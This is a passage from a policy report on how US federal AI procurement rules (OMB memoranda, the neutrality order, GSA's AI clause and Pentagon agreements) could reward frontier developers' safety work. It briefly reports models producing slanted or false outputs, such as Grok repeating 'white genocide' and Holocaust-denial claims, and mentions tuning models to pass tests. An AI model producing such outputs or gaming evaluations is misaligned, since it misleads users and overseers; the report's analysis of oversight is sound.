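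Even so, the rule mainly required disclosure. OMB set no minimum score for models and required no common set of tests. A developer could report worrying results on biological weapons and remain eligible. The documents also covered only the model on offer. Under the three-way distinction, the rule falls between a deployment-level safeguard and a developer-level practice.

M-24-18 also told suppliers of these models to make "best efforts" to remove known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from their training data. Unlike the documentation rule, this applied to how a developer built the model, and every customer would benefit. It was arguably the most direct duty the four memoranda placed on developers, though it dealt with illegal content rather than dangerous capabilities.

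None of the four memoranda made a purchase depend on how well a developer protects its model weights from theft, whether it submits to a company-wide audit, or whether it tests models it does not sell to the government. The two from 2025 do not require any red-teaming. In M-25-22, OMB suggests that agencies favour suppliers with good documentation of how they developed and tested their models, but the purpose is to make switching vendors easier.

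M-25-22 also recommends contract incentives, which an agency could in principle use to pay a developer more for safer work. The agency must first consider whether its measures reflect "desired business and mission outcomes". A bonus for fewer errors in the department's letters would easily meet that standard, but one for testing every model the company makes would be hard to justify.

The memoranda contain little about usage restrictions. M-24-18 called for licences that do not "unduly restrict" an agency's use of AI in reasonably expected ways. But it also directed agencies to consider asking for technical limits on their own staff, such as a model that refuses prompts for prohibited outputs. Neither administration used these memoranda to demand a contract term allowing any lawful use.

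### How agencies have carried out the rules

Agencies published their first compliance plans under M-24-10 in September 2024. Those that could not meet the December deadline had until 15 October to ask for more time, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. Because the administration changed, agencies had to write new plans in 2025. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, found that most agencies adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI but differed in how thoroughly they checked for it and how they applied the minimum practices. Some set strict limits on exceptions, such as the National Archives, which allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

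When the deadline for high-impact AI passed on 3 April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the State Department, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency among those that had. Others were still finishing or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. These findings rely largely on the agencies' own accounts, and an agency that reclassifies a use can report full compliance without adding safeguards.

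Federal hiring shows how much depends on whether a use is classified as high-impact. Under M-25-21, agencies must presume that pre-employment screening is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports. That reading is defensible if officials judge applicants for themselves. But OMB also says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, and an official with hundreds of applications may rely heavily on the AI's ranking.

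OMB also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a specific system if following it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security went further with a new policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, so OMB's limits on waivers do not cover those bans.

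Some agencies may lack the staff to provide the safeguards. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight for high-impact AI, and any agency that can't is supposed to obtain a waiver or stop using the system. If human review becomes rarer, more will depend on how carefully the developer tested the model before selling it, and M-25-22 gives agencies little reason to ask about that testing.

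The rules are also hard to follow. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that AI guidance layered on top of the FAR left agencies and vendors unsure when in a purchase they should assess risks. In December 2025, OMB added more requirements with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), which requires contracts for large language models to include terms on ideological neutrality. As of early July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement for M-25-21 or M-25-22.

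## How have executive orders used contract terms for aims other than safety?

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and politically neutral. That December, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which turned the order into contract terms. The order sets a standard for how developers build a model, and the memorandum adds a list of required documents, a channel for complaints and a link between compliance and payment. An administration that wanted to reward safety testing could reuse most of these terms, because few of them are specific to politics.

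### The two principles

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to procure "only those LLMs developed in accordance with" two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

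That last exception makes the neutrality principle much easier to meet. Trump told OMB to let vendors disclose ideological judgments through documents such as evaluations or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. A developer whose model has an ideological slant could arguably comply by showing the agency the instructions that produce it. OMB also had to allow for technical limitations, let vendors take different approaches and, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights.

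If an agency ends a contract because the vendor has not fixed a violation within a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service. For a chatbot that 10,000 employees use every day, that cost could exceed the price of a cheap subscription.

### What OMB told agencies to put in contracts

OMB issued M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo repeated the two principles almost word for word but dropped "such as DEI", so the contract standard no longer singles out one ideology.

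The memorandum covers any large language model an agency buys, whatever the use. This includes the department's letter-drafting chatbot, although the safeguards for high-impact AI usually wouldn't apply to it. Agencies must also ask about language models inside other software they buy. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration, and free open-source models, though agencies should check those models before using them.

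New solicitations and orders had to include the terms immediately. Agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

OMB also told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This is meant to support termination for default (ending a contract because the supplier failed to do what it promised) if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it. The order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy only compliant models after that, but without OMB's instructions on how to check compliance.

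### Which documents also carry safety information

Agencies must request a minimum set of documents and features for every purchase. They may ask for more when the planned use warrants it, such as when the public will use the model directly. Much of this material is also relevant to safety.

| What agencies request | When | Safety information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | Uses the developer forbids, such as weapons development |
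| Model, system or data card | Always | Known risks, the developer's response to them, and test scores |
| User guides | Always | Warnings about when the model is unreliable |
| Feedback channel | Always | Reports of harmful outputs, if the vendor accepts them |
| Details of training and system prompts | If the agency needs more | Safety filters, red-teaming for bias, and any training outside the United States |
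| Evaluation results | If the agency needs more | Scores for honesty and accuracy |
| Controls for the customer | If the agency needs more | Extra filters and instructions the agency can add |
| Changes by a company other than the developer | If the agency needs more | Whether a reseller has altered the developer's safeguards |

The system card is the most useful of these for safety, because frontier developers often use it to report tests for dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 the Trump administration rescinded M-24-18, which had instructed agencies to collect developers' safety test results. Eight months later, M-26-04 told agencies to request documents that often contain the same results.

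In a footnote, OMB also allows agencies to look beyond bias and use the disclosures "more broadly in the evaluation of offers" if the solicitation includes a relevant factor. The department could announce that it will give credit for thorough testing on biological weapons, then compare the system cards it receives. That may be the easiest way to reward a developer's safety work under OMB's current rules.

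However, if a developer's card leaves those tests out, the memorandum gives the department no basis for demanding results on biological weapons. OMB says that requests for further information should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles, and the red-teaming it mentions is for bias.

### How a safety version would work

The Energy Department has already written a clause that comes close to a safety condition. Its May 2026 letter on carrying out OMB's memorandum lets officials ask a contractor for all the "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed", not just tests for bias. Contractors must document known risks and give advance written notice of changes to their safety policies that are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of what the government receives.

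Under the clause, officials respond to a violation by sending a written notice, and the contractor must carry out an acceptable plan to fix the problem at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't do so in time, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The same terms apply to subcontractors at every tier, so they should reach a developer that sells through another company. A drafter could replace the neutrality standard with a duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and these steps would still make sense.

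The reporting channel would be harder to adapt to a safety clause. An employee who uses a model to draft letters can notice and report a slanted draft, but won't learn from that work whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether the developer guards the model's weights properly. A safety clause would need reports from people who can find out, such as outside evaluators or the developer's engineers.

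The neutrality terms also apply only to the model the agency is buying. A developer might meet them by giving federal customers a different system prompt, while its public product stays the same. So although the order refers to how a model is "developed", a developer may be able to comply without changing how it trains the model. To prevent similarly easy compliance, a safety condition would have to name the required practice and say when the developer must carry it out.

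### The arguments over the order

The administration justifies the order by distinguishing between regulating AI and buying it. According to the order, officials should be slow to regulate how privately sold AI models work, but they have a duty not to buy models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Supporters of a safety condition could make almost the same argument.

The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when generating images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

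A chatbot that puts false history or party slogans into a department's letters to the public is a worse product, so a federal buyer has good reason to care about neutrality. The neutrality terms therefore have a closer link to the purchase than a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would. That link should help the government if a contractor challenges the terms under the Procurement Act, although the order does not cite that act as its authority.

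Critics object that nobody can tell when a model meets the standard. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in opposing the principles when GSA put them in its draft contract terms. The four groups argued that the draft doesn't explain how to implement or measure "historical accuracy" and "objectivity". Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had complaints about the draft.

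Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, goes further and argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. This objection is too strong, because an agency can test a model's accuracy on questions with known answers, whatever goes on inside the model.

Neutrality is harder to measure, but some testing is possible. The Energy Department's clause defines it as not systematically favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, and calls for "prompt-pair" tests where feasible. For example, a tester might ask a model to summarise each party's tax plan and compare the tone of the two answers. Someone still has to choose the pairs and decide how large a difference counts as bias, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

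Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate themselves. OMB lets agencies rely on a vendor's own bias tests and benchmark scores, and it sets no minimum content for a system card. xAI released Grok 4 without a card. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about it, and the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". M-25-22 partly addresses this objection by requiring contracts to let agencies test the AI regularly. But an agency that buys an ordinary chatbot can decline to run those tests and still comply with M-26-04.

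Hickok calls the treatment of existing contracts a "massive loophole", because most major developers already had federal deals when OMB issued the memorandum. xAI's 18-month contract dates from September 2025, so unless it is amended, it could run on its old terms until about March 2027. The administration can reply that an agency cannot always change a contract without the other party's agreement. The order asks for changes only where they are practicable and consistent with the contract.

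She complains that feedback usually goes to the vendor, which has an interest in playing down problems. OMB also required agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, but it did not tell them what to do with the reports.

The most serious objection concerns speech. EPIC and its partners warn that officials could apply the government's own benchmarks to undefined terms to push developers to change their models to suit whichever administration is in power. A developer that refused could lose the contract and owe decommissioning costs.

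Defenders can answer that a developer may sell any model it likes to everyone else, and can often comply by disclosing its choices. Terms that govern only the federal version of a model would probably also be permissible under the Supreme Court's HIV/AIDS funding decision, because they do not restrict the public version. But maintaining two versions costs money, and a developer may decide to change the model for everyone. Supporters of a safety condition hope for this kind of spillover, so they have reason to take seriously how spillover could affect political speech.

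### What agencies have done since March 2026

Agencies have moved at different speeds, and the Interior Department acted before the deadline. In January, *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) told the department's buyers to put the principles into solicitations and awards. It also told acquisition teams to explore rewards, such as bonuses, for staff who accept risk responsibly to speed up purchases. An official who could earn such a reward may be reluctant to delay a contract because a system card lacks detail.

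The Energy Department issued its clause in May, two months after the deadline. It applies the clause only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, which is narrower than OMB's rule. The department also left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories, because it had not decided how to apply the policy to research. The Pentagon sent guidance to its acquisition leaders in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

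There is much less evidence of enforcement. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh", but in March 2026 Hickok found that the administration had imposed none. A coalition that included her organisation had complained to OMB that Grok violated the order, citing outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust denial talking points. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform for more than three million military and civilian staff.

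Since then, no agency appears to have publicly withheld payment or ended a contract under the principles. Officials who knowingly keep paying for a model that violates the terms would weaken any later fraud claim.

### The diversity certification

Trump had used contract terms in a similar way six months before the AI order. Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025), requires every federal contractor and grant recipient to certify that it runs no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, and to agree that its compliance with that law is material to payment. The certification covers all of a company's programmes, including those without federal funding. Its scope resembles that of a requirement to test every model a developer makes.

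The city of Baltimore and two academic associations sued, and a district judge in Maryland blocked the certification nationwide. The Fourth Circuit put that ruling on hold and overturned it in February 2026. Chief Judge Diaz (2026), in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, wrote that the certification's company-wide reach gave the court "some pause, but not enough". Companies only had to confirm that they obeyed existing law, and nobody has a First Amendment right to break it. Companies could still sue if officials later misread the law in a particular case.

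A safety order could rely on this reasoning only where another law already required the practice. A certification that a developer complied with an existing testing statute would look much like the diversity certification. Without such a statute, the order would create a new duty for the whole company, and the government would have to defend that duty on other grounds.

Diaz's opinion also gives some support for using imprecise terms. The plaintiffs had challenged a companion order to end "equity-related" grants and contracts because it did not define the phrase. The court followed a Supreme Court decision on arts funding, which held that vagueness matters less when the government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign". But a court might require the AI neutrality terms to be clearer, because they bind the contractor directly, whereas the companion order was an instruction to officials.

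The certification could change companies' behaviour even though it added nothing to the law. Diaz accepted that recipients faced a "lose-lose-lose choice": change their programmes, certify and risk a fraud claim, or give up federal money. A cautious company might drop lawful programmes. In a separate case, a federal court in Chicago barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against its contractors and grant recipients, and later kept that injunction in place, according to the law firm Ogletree.

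### How quickly the terms can change

In March 2026 Trump issued another order on contractors' diversity practices, Executive Order 14398. The order, published as *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026), includes the full text of a contract clause that bars racially discriminatory diversity activities, gives agencies access to company records and allows agencies to exclude violators from future contracts. It cites the Procurement Act and argues that such activities increase staff turnover and shrink the pool of workers, and that contractors pass the costs on to the government. It gives no figures, which could matter to a judge as demanding as Nelson was about the minimum wage.

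According to the law firm McDermott (2026), agencies had to put the clause in all solicitations from 24 April, 29 days after Trump signed the order, and add it to existing contracts by 24 July. Officials had discretion only over contracts ending in 2026. The AI order, by contrast, left OMB to write guidance and each agency to work out its own procedures, and the Pentagon was still issuing instructions 15 months later. Much of the difference in speed probably comes from having a single clause ready on the first day. The fixed date for existing contracts suggests that the administration could have pressed harder for changes to its existing AI deals.

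In October 2026 the same Maryland judge declined to block the new order. *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that he read the order as banning only intentional discrimination that was already illegal. The group representing the plaintiffs said the court had also limited the clause to work on the contract that contains it. A suit by 19 states and Washington, DC, is pending in the same court.

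An order can also end a long-standing condition as quickly as it creates a new one. Since 1965, an executive order had required contractors to take affirmative action to hire minorities and women. Trump revoked it in one sentence of his January 2025 order and let contractors keep following the old rules for 90 days. He then used the same contracts to discourage some of the practices the old order had encouraged.

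## What does GSA require of companies that sell AI to the whole government?

GSA has so far used its bargaining power with the large AI suppliers to get low prices, protect government data, and secure the right to test a model or stop using it. Its standard AI clause does not appear to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, protect their model weights, or submit to outside audits. GSA could set the same safety condition for all these suppliers at once.

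### The OneGov deals

GSA negotiates with software makers on behalf of all agencies under a programme called OneGov, though many of the early offers still went through resellers. In August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its schedule, and their developers offered them to agencies for almost nothing. Other AI companies made similar offers, most of which appear in *OneGov IT*, GSA's online list of discounts.

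| Company | First offer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT at $1 per user for a year | New 27-month agreement from 1 October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude at $1 per agency for up to a year | New agreement announced on 27 October 2026 |
| Google | Gemini at $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended again in November 2026 |
| xAI | Grok at $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | First offer runs to 14 March 2027 |
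| Perplexity | AI search and drafting tool at $0.25 per agency | First offer runs to 30 April 2027 |
| Microsoft | Copilot free for the first year, with discounts on other software | Dates vary by product |

GSA (2025) says Anthropic's first offer covered all three branches of government and included technical help. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI deals, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Far fewer people may use them. OpenAI said it had more than 1 million government users, including state and local employees.

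The newer agreements charge for use. GSA obtained a 50% discount on OpenAI's price per token (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), with no minimum order. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount, also with no minimum. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) covers the latest extension of Google's deal.

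At $1 per agency, a developer that lost its federal customers lost almost no revenue, so a safety condition could have influenced it only through its hopes of later sales. Now that agencies pay for what they use, a developer that failed to meet a condition would risk losing substantial income.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, doubts that agencies can bargain hard when contracts come up for renewal. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026, because employees would come to depend on the tools. She is probably right that few departments could now give up chatbots altogether. But an agency that can order ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini from the same schedule can still credibly threaten to leave any one of them. GSA therefore has the most leverage when it sets a condition that at least one large developer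 already meets.

Little is known about any safety terms in the deals. In its list, GSA promises "consistent expectations around support, patching, and access controls", which concern product security. OpenAI's new agreement also includes GSA's AI terms, which GSA describes as a way to safeguard government data.

### Removal from the schedule and from USAi

GSA can withdraw a developer's access within a day. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its usage restrictions for the Pentagon. GSA immediately removed Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi, its platform for trying out AI models. A senior GSA official said the company's OneGov deal was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

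A federal court in California paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic to its earlier position (GSA, 2026). The company later extended its first deal by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). It announced the new agreement on 27 October. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude across civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, even though the company was off the schedule for a month.

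GSA controls which models USAi offers, so it could require developers to pass a safety test before admission, and its testing agreement with CAISI might provide that test. But Anthropic's removal followed a presidential directive and its return followed a court order, and neither depended on how Claude had performed in a test. A place on USAi would also be a modest reward, because it gives a developer a chance to impress buyers but doesn't guarantee sales.

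### What happened to the any-lawful-use term

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, a week after removing Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents that dispute as background to the draft.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) included a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If the department with 10,000 employees had asked its chatbot to profile members of the public from their social media posts, and the law allowed it, the developer's policy against surveillance would not have been a valid reason to refuse.

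However, GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would have had to remove any filter or instruction that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals it had trained into the model. The term would therefore have affected developers more if they added their limits after training. The draft also let an agency and a vendor change the licence for a particular order, so a developer could have kept a restriction if the agency agreed.

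Another term would have made vendors disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with any framework other than US federal rules. A developer that had changed its model to satisfy European safety law, for example, would have had to tell the contracting officer within 30 days of the award.

GSA withdrew the any-lawful-use licence in the redraft it published on 17 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause probably omits it too, because *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final text at length and mentions no such licence. The clause still overrides a vendor's own terms where they conflict, but a developer's ban on surveillance would conflict with it only if the clause promised the government unrestricted use. The Pentagon has its own any-lawful-use directive, so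 GSA's change does not settle the matter for military contracts.

GSA issued the final text of the clause in late September as a class deviation (memo RGO-2026-01). The deviation took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier, and they can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to schedule contracts through a refresh on 6 November. GSA can rescind a class deviation without formal rulemaking, so a developer cannot count on the terms lasting.

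### Who has to comply

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Such products include chatbots, AI agents and document tools. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause does not apply if a contractor uses AI only internally, or if the agency neither needs nor uses the AI in a product. GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the schedule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

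BSA, a software trade group, wanted GSA to exempt AI providers unless they build and run custom systems for the government. GSA did not accept this proposal, which would have exempted nearly everything frontier developers sell, including the department's chatbot.

Companies fought hardest over who else must follow the terms. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June redraft extended obligations down the whole supply chain, including to developers that might have no contract with the government. Will reports that Nvidia and Palantir objected for opposite reasons. Nvidia worried that agencies would lose access to open models, which anyone can download, because the companies that publish them may never see government data and could not meet the terms. Palantir sells a platform that runs other companies' models,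 and it did not want to answer for models it does not control.

Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that principle. A prime contractor now needs to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that both handle government data and work on designing, developing, deploying or running the model. Palantir got less of what it wanted, because the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

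Covering companies according to whether they handle government data makes sense for data protection, but it is the wrong rule for developer-level safety. Suppose the department buys its chatbot from a cloud company that runs a frontier developer's model on the cloud company's servers. If the developer never handles the department's letters, the clause doesn't seem to cover the developer. Yet only the developer can test the model before its first release, and a thief could steal the weights from the developer's own systems. This gap could grow because Anthropic plans to extend its federal discount to purchases through cloud providers.

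GSA also changed its treatment of open models. The March draft banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the rules on foreign origin and control down to suppliers of other open-source components or "fully open" models, whose weights, code and training data are all public. This exception does not cover open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights but keep the training code and data private.

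This distinction has a plausible security rationale, since outsiders can check a fully open model more thoroughly for hidden flaws. But it does not reflect how dangerous a model is. Anyone can download a fully open model and remove its safeguards, and the clause does not require anyone to test what the model could do without them. Still, more than 230 companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, reasonably warned in a July letter defending open-weight models that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because those can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders cannot see.

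### Notice, testing and suspension

The clause requires vendors to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same deadline applies to changes that materially increase bias or make the model less truthful or effective. In the March draft, the notice had to explain the purpose of the change, how the vendor had evaluated it and any new risks.

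This is the clause's most direct reference to a developer's safety work. If an update made the chatbot easier to trick into revealing personal data, the department would learn about it in time to restrict the chatbot's use. But the vendor can make the change before telling anyone and does not need permission. The duty also depends on how the model behaved before, so a developer that sold a model with few guardrails has little to report, while a careful developer may have to notify the government each time it relaxes an overcautious filter.

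The government also "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". OMB had already told agencies to secure the right to test the AI they buy, and the GSA clause gives them ready-made wording that covers safety. Officials could use the clause to check whether a model helps with biological weapons. Under the March draft, GSA could keep its test questions secret, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

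But the clause does not require anyone to run these tests, and the terms Will quotes set no pass mark. The March draft's tests covered only the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a company could pass by putting strict filters on the federal product alone. The tests would also usually come after the purchase, when a dangerous model may already have been on public sale for months.

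If officials dislike what they find, they can stop using the model. The June redraft let the government suspend use until the vendor had fixed its performance problems. The final text is broader: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". Suspension would hardly have mattered to a developer earning $1 from an agency. But if the agency pays by use, suspension stops its payments, so it could be a real penalty for poor safety.

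The same breadth makes suspension an unreliable incentive. Officials could suspend a model for failing a safety test or for refusing a lawful request. A developer probably no longer breaks the GSA clause by keeping its usage restrictions, but it can still lose the business. The clause would reward safety work more reliably if it tied suspension to specified failures.

Vendors must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. The March draft instead applied that deadline to confirmed or suspected security incidents. Most of the clause concerns government data, so many violation reports will probably be about data too. But a vendor would presumably also have to report having hidden a weakened guardrail.

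GSA has limited how much a vendor can owe when an agency terminates its contract. In March it proposed that a vendor pay all reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency terminated the contract for noncompliance with the neutrality principles. The June redraft introduced a cap and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected order. A developer would owe at most $100,000 on a $400,000 chatbot order from the department, and at most 25 cents on a $1 order like those under the first OneGov deals.

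### From neutrality to accuracy

The drafts also included the two "unbiased AI principles" that OMB's memorandum M-26-04 requires in AI contracts. The June redraft made this duty stricter than it was in the March version, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Civil liberties groups and companies objected, and GSA removed most of this language and also dropped the ban on building partisan judgments into a model.

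In its place, vendors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Tillipman, who said the revisions showed how unworkable the original requirement was. GSA also appears to have adopted her proposal for deciding which records about an agency's use of AI need protection. The test is whether a record exists because the government used the model, and whether it reveals how the government works, alone or combined with other records.

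Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the shorter text but warned that an official could still read it broadly to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" because people disagree about what counts as ideological. The concern is reasonable, because officials can choose the test and then suspend the model without having to show that it failed. Vendors must still hand over documents about the neutrality principles on request.

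The word "train" is the most useful part of the new text for developer-level safety, because it makes the duty cover how a developer makes the model as well as how it sets up the federal version. GSA could use the same structure to require reasonable efforts to train a model not to help users make biological weapons. That duty would still cover only the models the government buys, and "reasonable efforts" is a loose standard.

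### What a safer developer gains

The GSA clause mainly protects the government as a buyer, but it gives a careful developer some small advantages. Such a developer probably already has the documents that officials may request, and its models are less likely to fail a safety test. But the known terms don't give it extra credit, a higher price or wider access for its practices. A careless rival can sell on the same terms until an official finds a reason to suspend its model.

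GSA could use its testing rights to create a modest reward for safety without adding new duties for developers. Agencies must still follow the ordinary ordering rules and compare quotations when they buy through OneGov. If GSA ran the same safety tests on every model in the catalogue and gave agencies the results, a developer with better results could win more orders, and under the new pricing those orders would bring in revenue. The March draft provided for giving results to vendors so they could fix problems, but not for using them to compare suppliers.

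A condition on how developers treat all their models would be much more contentious. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association whose members make a significant share of GSA contract sales, argued that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". That objection is weaker when the contractor is the developer, because it controls its own testing and security. When the contractor is a cloud company or a platform like Palantir, GSA would need to bind the developer separately, even if the developer never handles government data.

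Palantir also urged GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms are incompatible with normal commercial practice. GSA went ahead anyway. Federal law limits the clauses that agencies can add to commercial contracts on their own initiative, so Palantir's argument about commercial practice would be stronger against a requirement to test models the government is not buying. GSA has not yet set dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

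## What do defense and intelligence contracts ask of frontier developers?

The Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers mainly ask for access to their newest models, help from their engineers, and permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. GSA dropped the "any lawful purpose" demand from its civilian clause in June 2026, but the Pentagon has made it standard for work on classified networks. The known contract terms contain almost nothing about how a developer tests or protects the models it sells to everyone. Congress has told the Pentagon to set security standards for its AI suppliers, and this is the most promising rule for developer-level safety.

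### The four agreements of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, although OpenAI's agreement had started a month earlier (CDAO 2025). All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that Pentagon contracting officials tailor the terms of these agreements instead of using standard government terms. Officials could therefore add a testing requirement without changing any regulation, but they would have to negotiate it with each company.

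Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, and the Pentagon committed 1% of that at the start. HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590013* shows $1,999,998 for Google, and HigherGov lists the same sum for Anthropic. A fourth award on the same terms went to AIQ Phase LLC, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). The award's date and agreement number suggest that AIQ Phase is xAI's contracting entity. By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement to June 2027 and raised its recorded commitment by one dollar, as HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows. By then, U.S. Cyber Command had also committed $3.5 million to a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI for AI training, according to HigherGov.

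The Pentagon said the awards would help it develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. In September 2026, a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The companies also agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. In return, the Pentagon could give them test datasets and briefings on military operations.

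The closest these agreements come to a safety condition is a requirement for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies help officials anticipate the dangers of future models. These exercises could give the Pentagon early warning of a dangerous capability, but the released text does not require a developer to run any particular test or to hold back a model that does badly.

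Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessments instead. She is right when the question is whether a model is safe enough to use, but the Pentagon has little alternative to developers' own reports for early warning, because outsiders rarely know what a developer is about to release.

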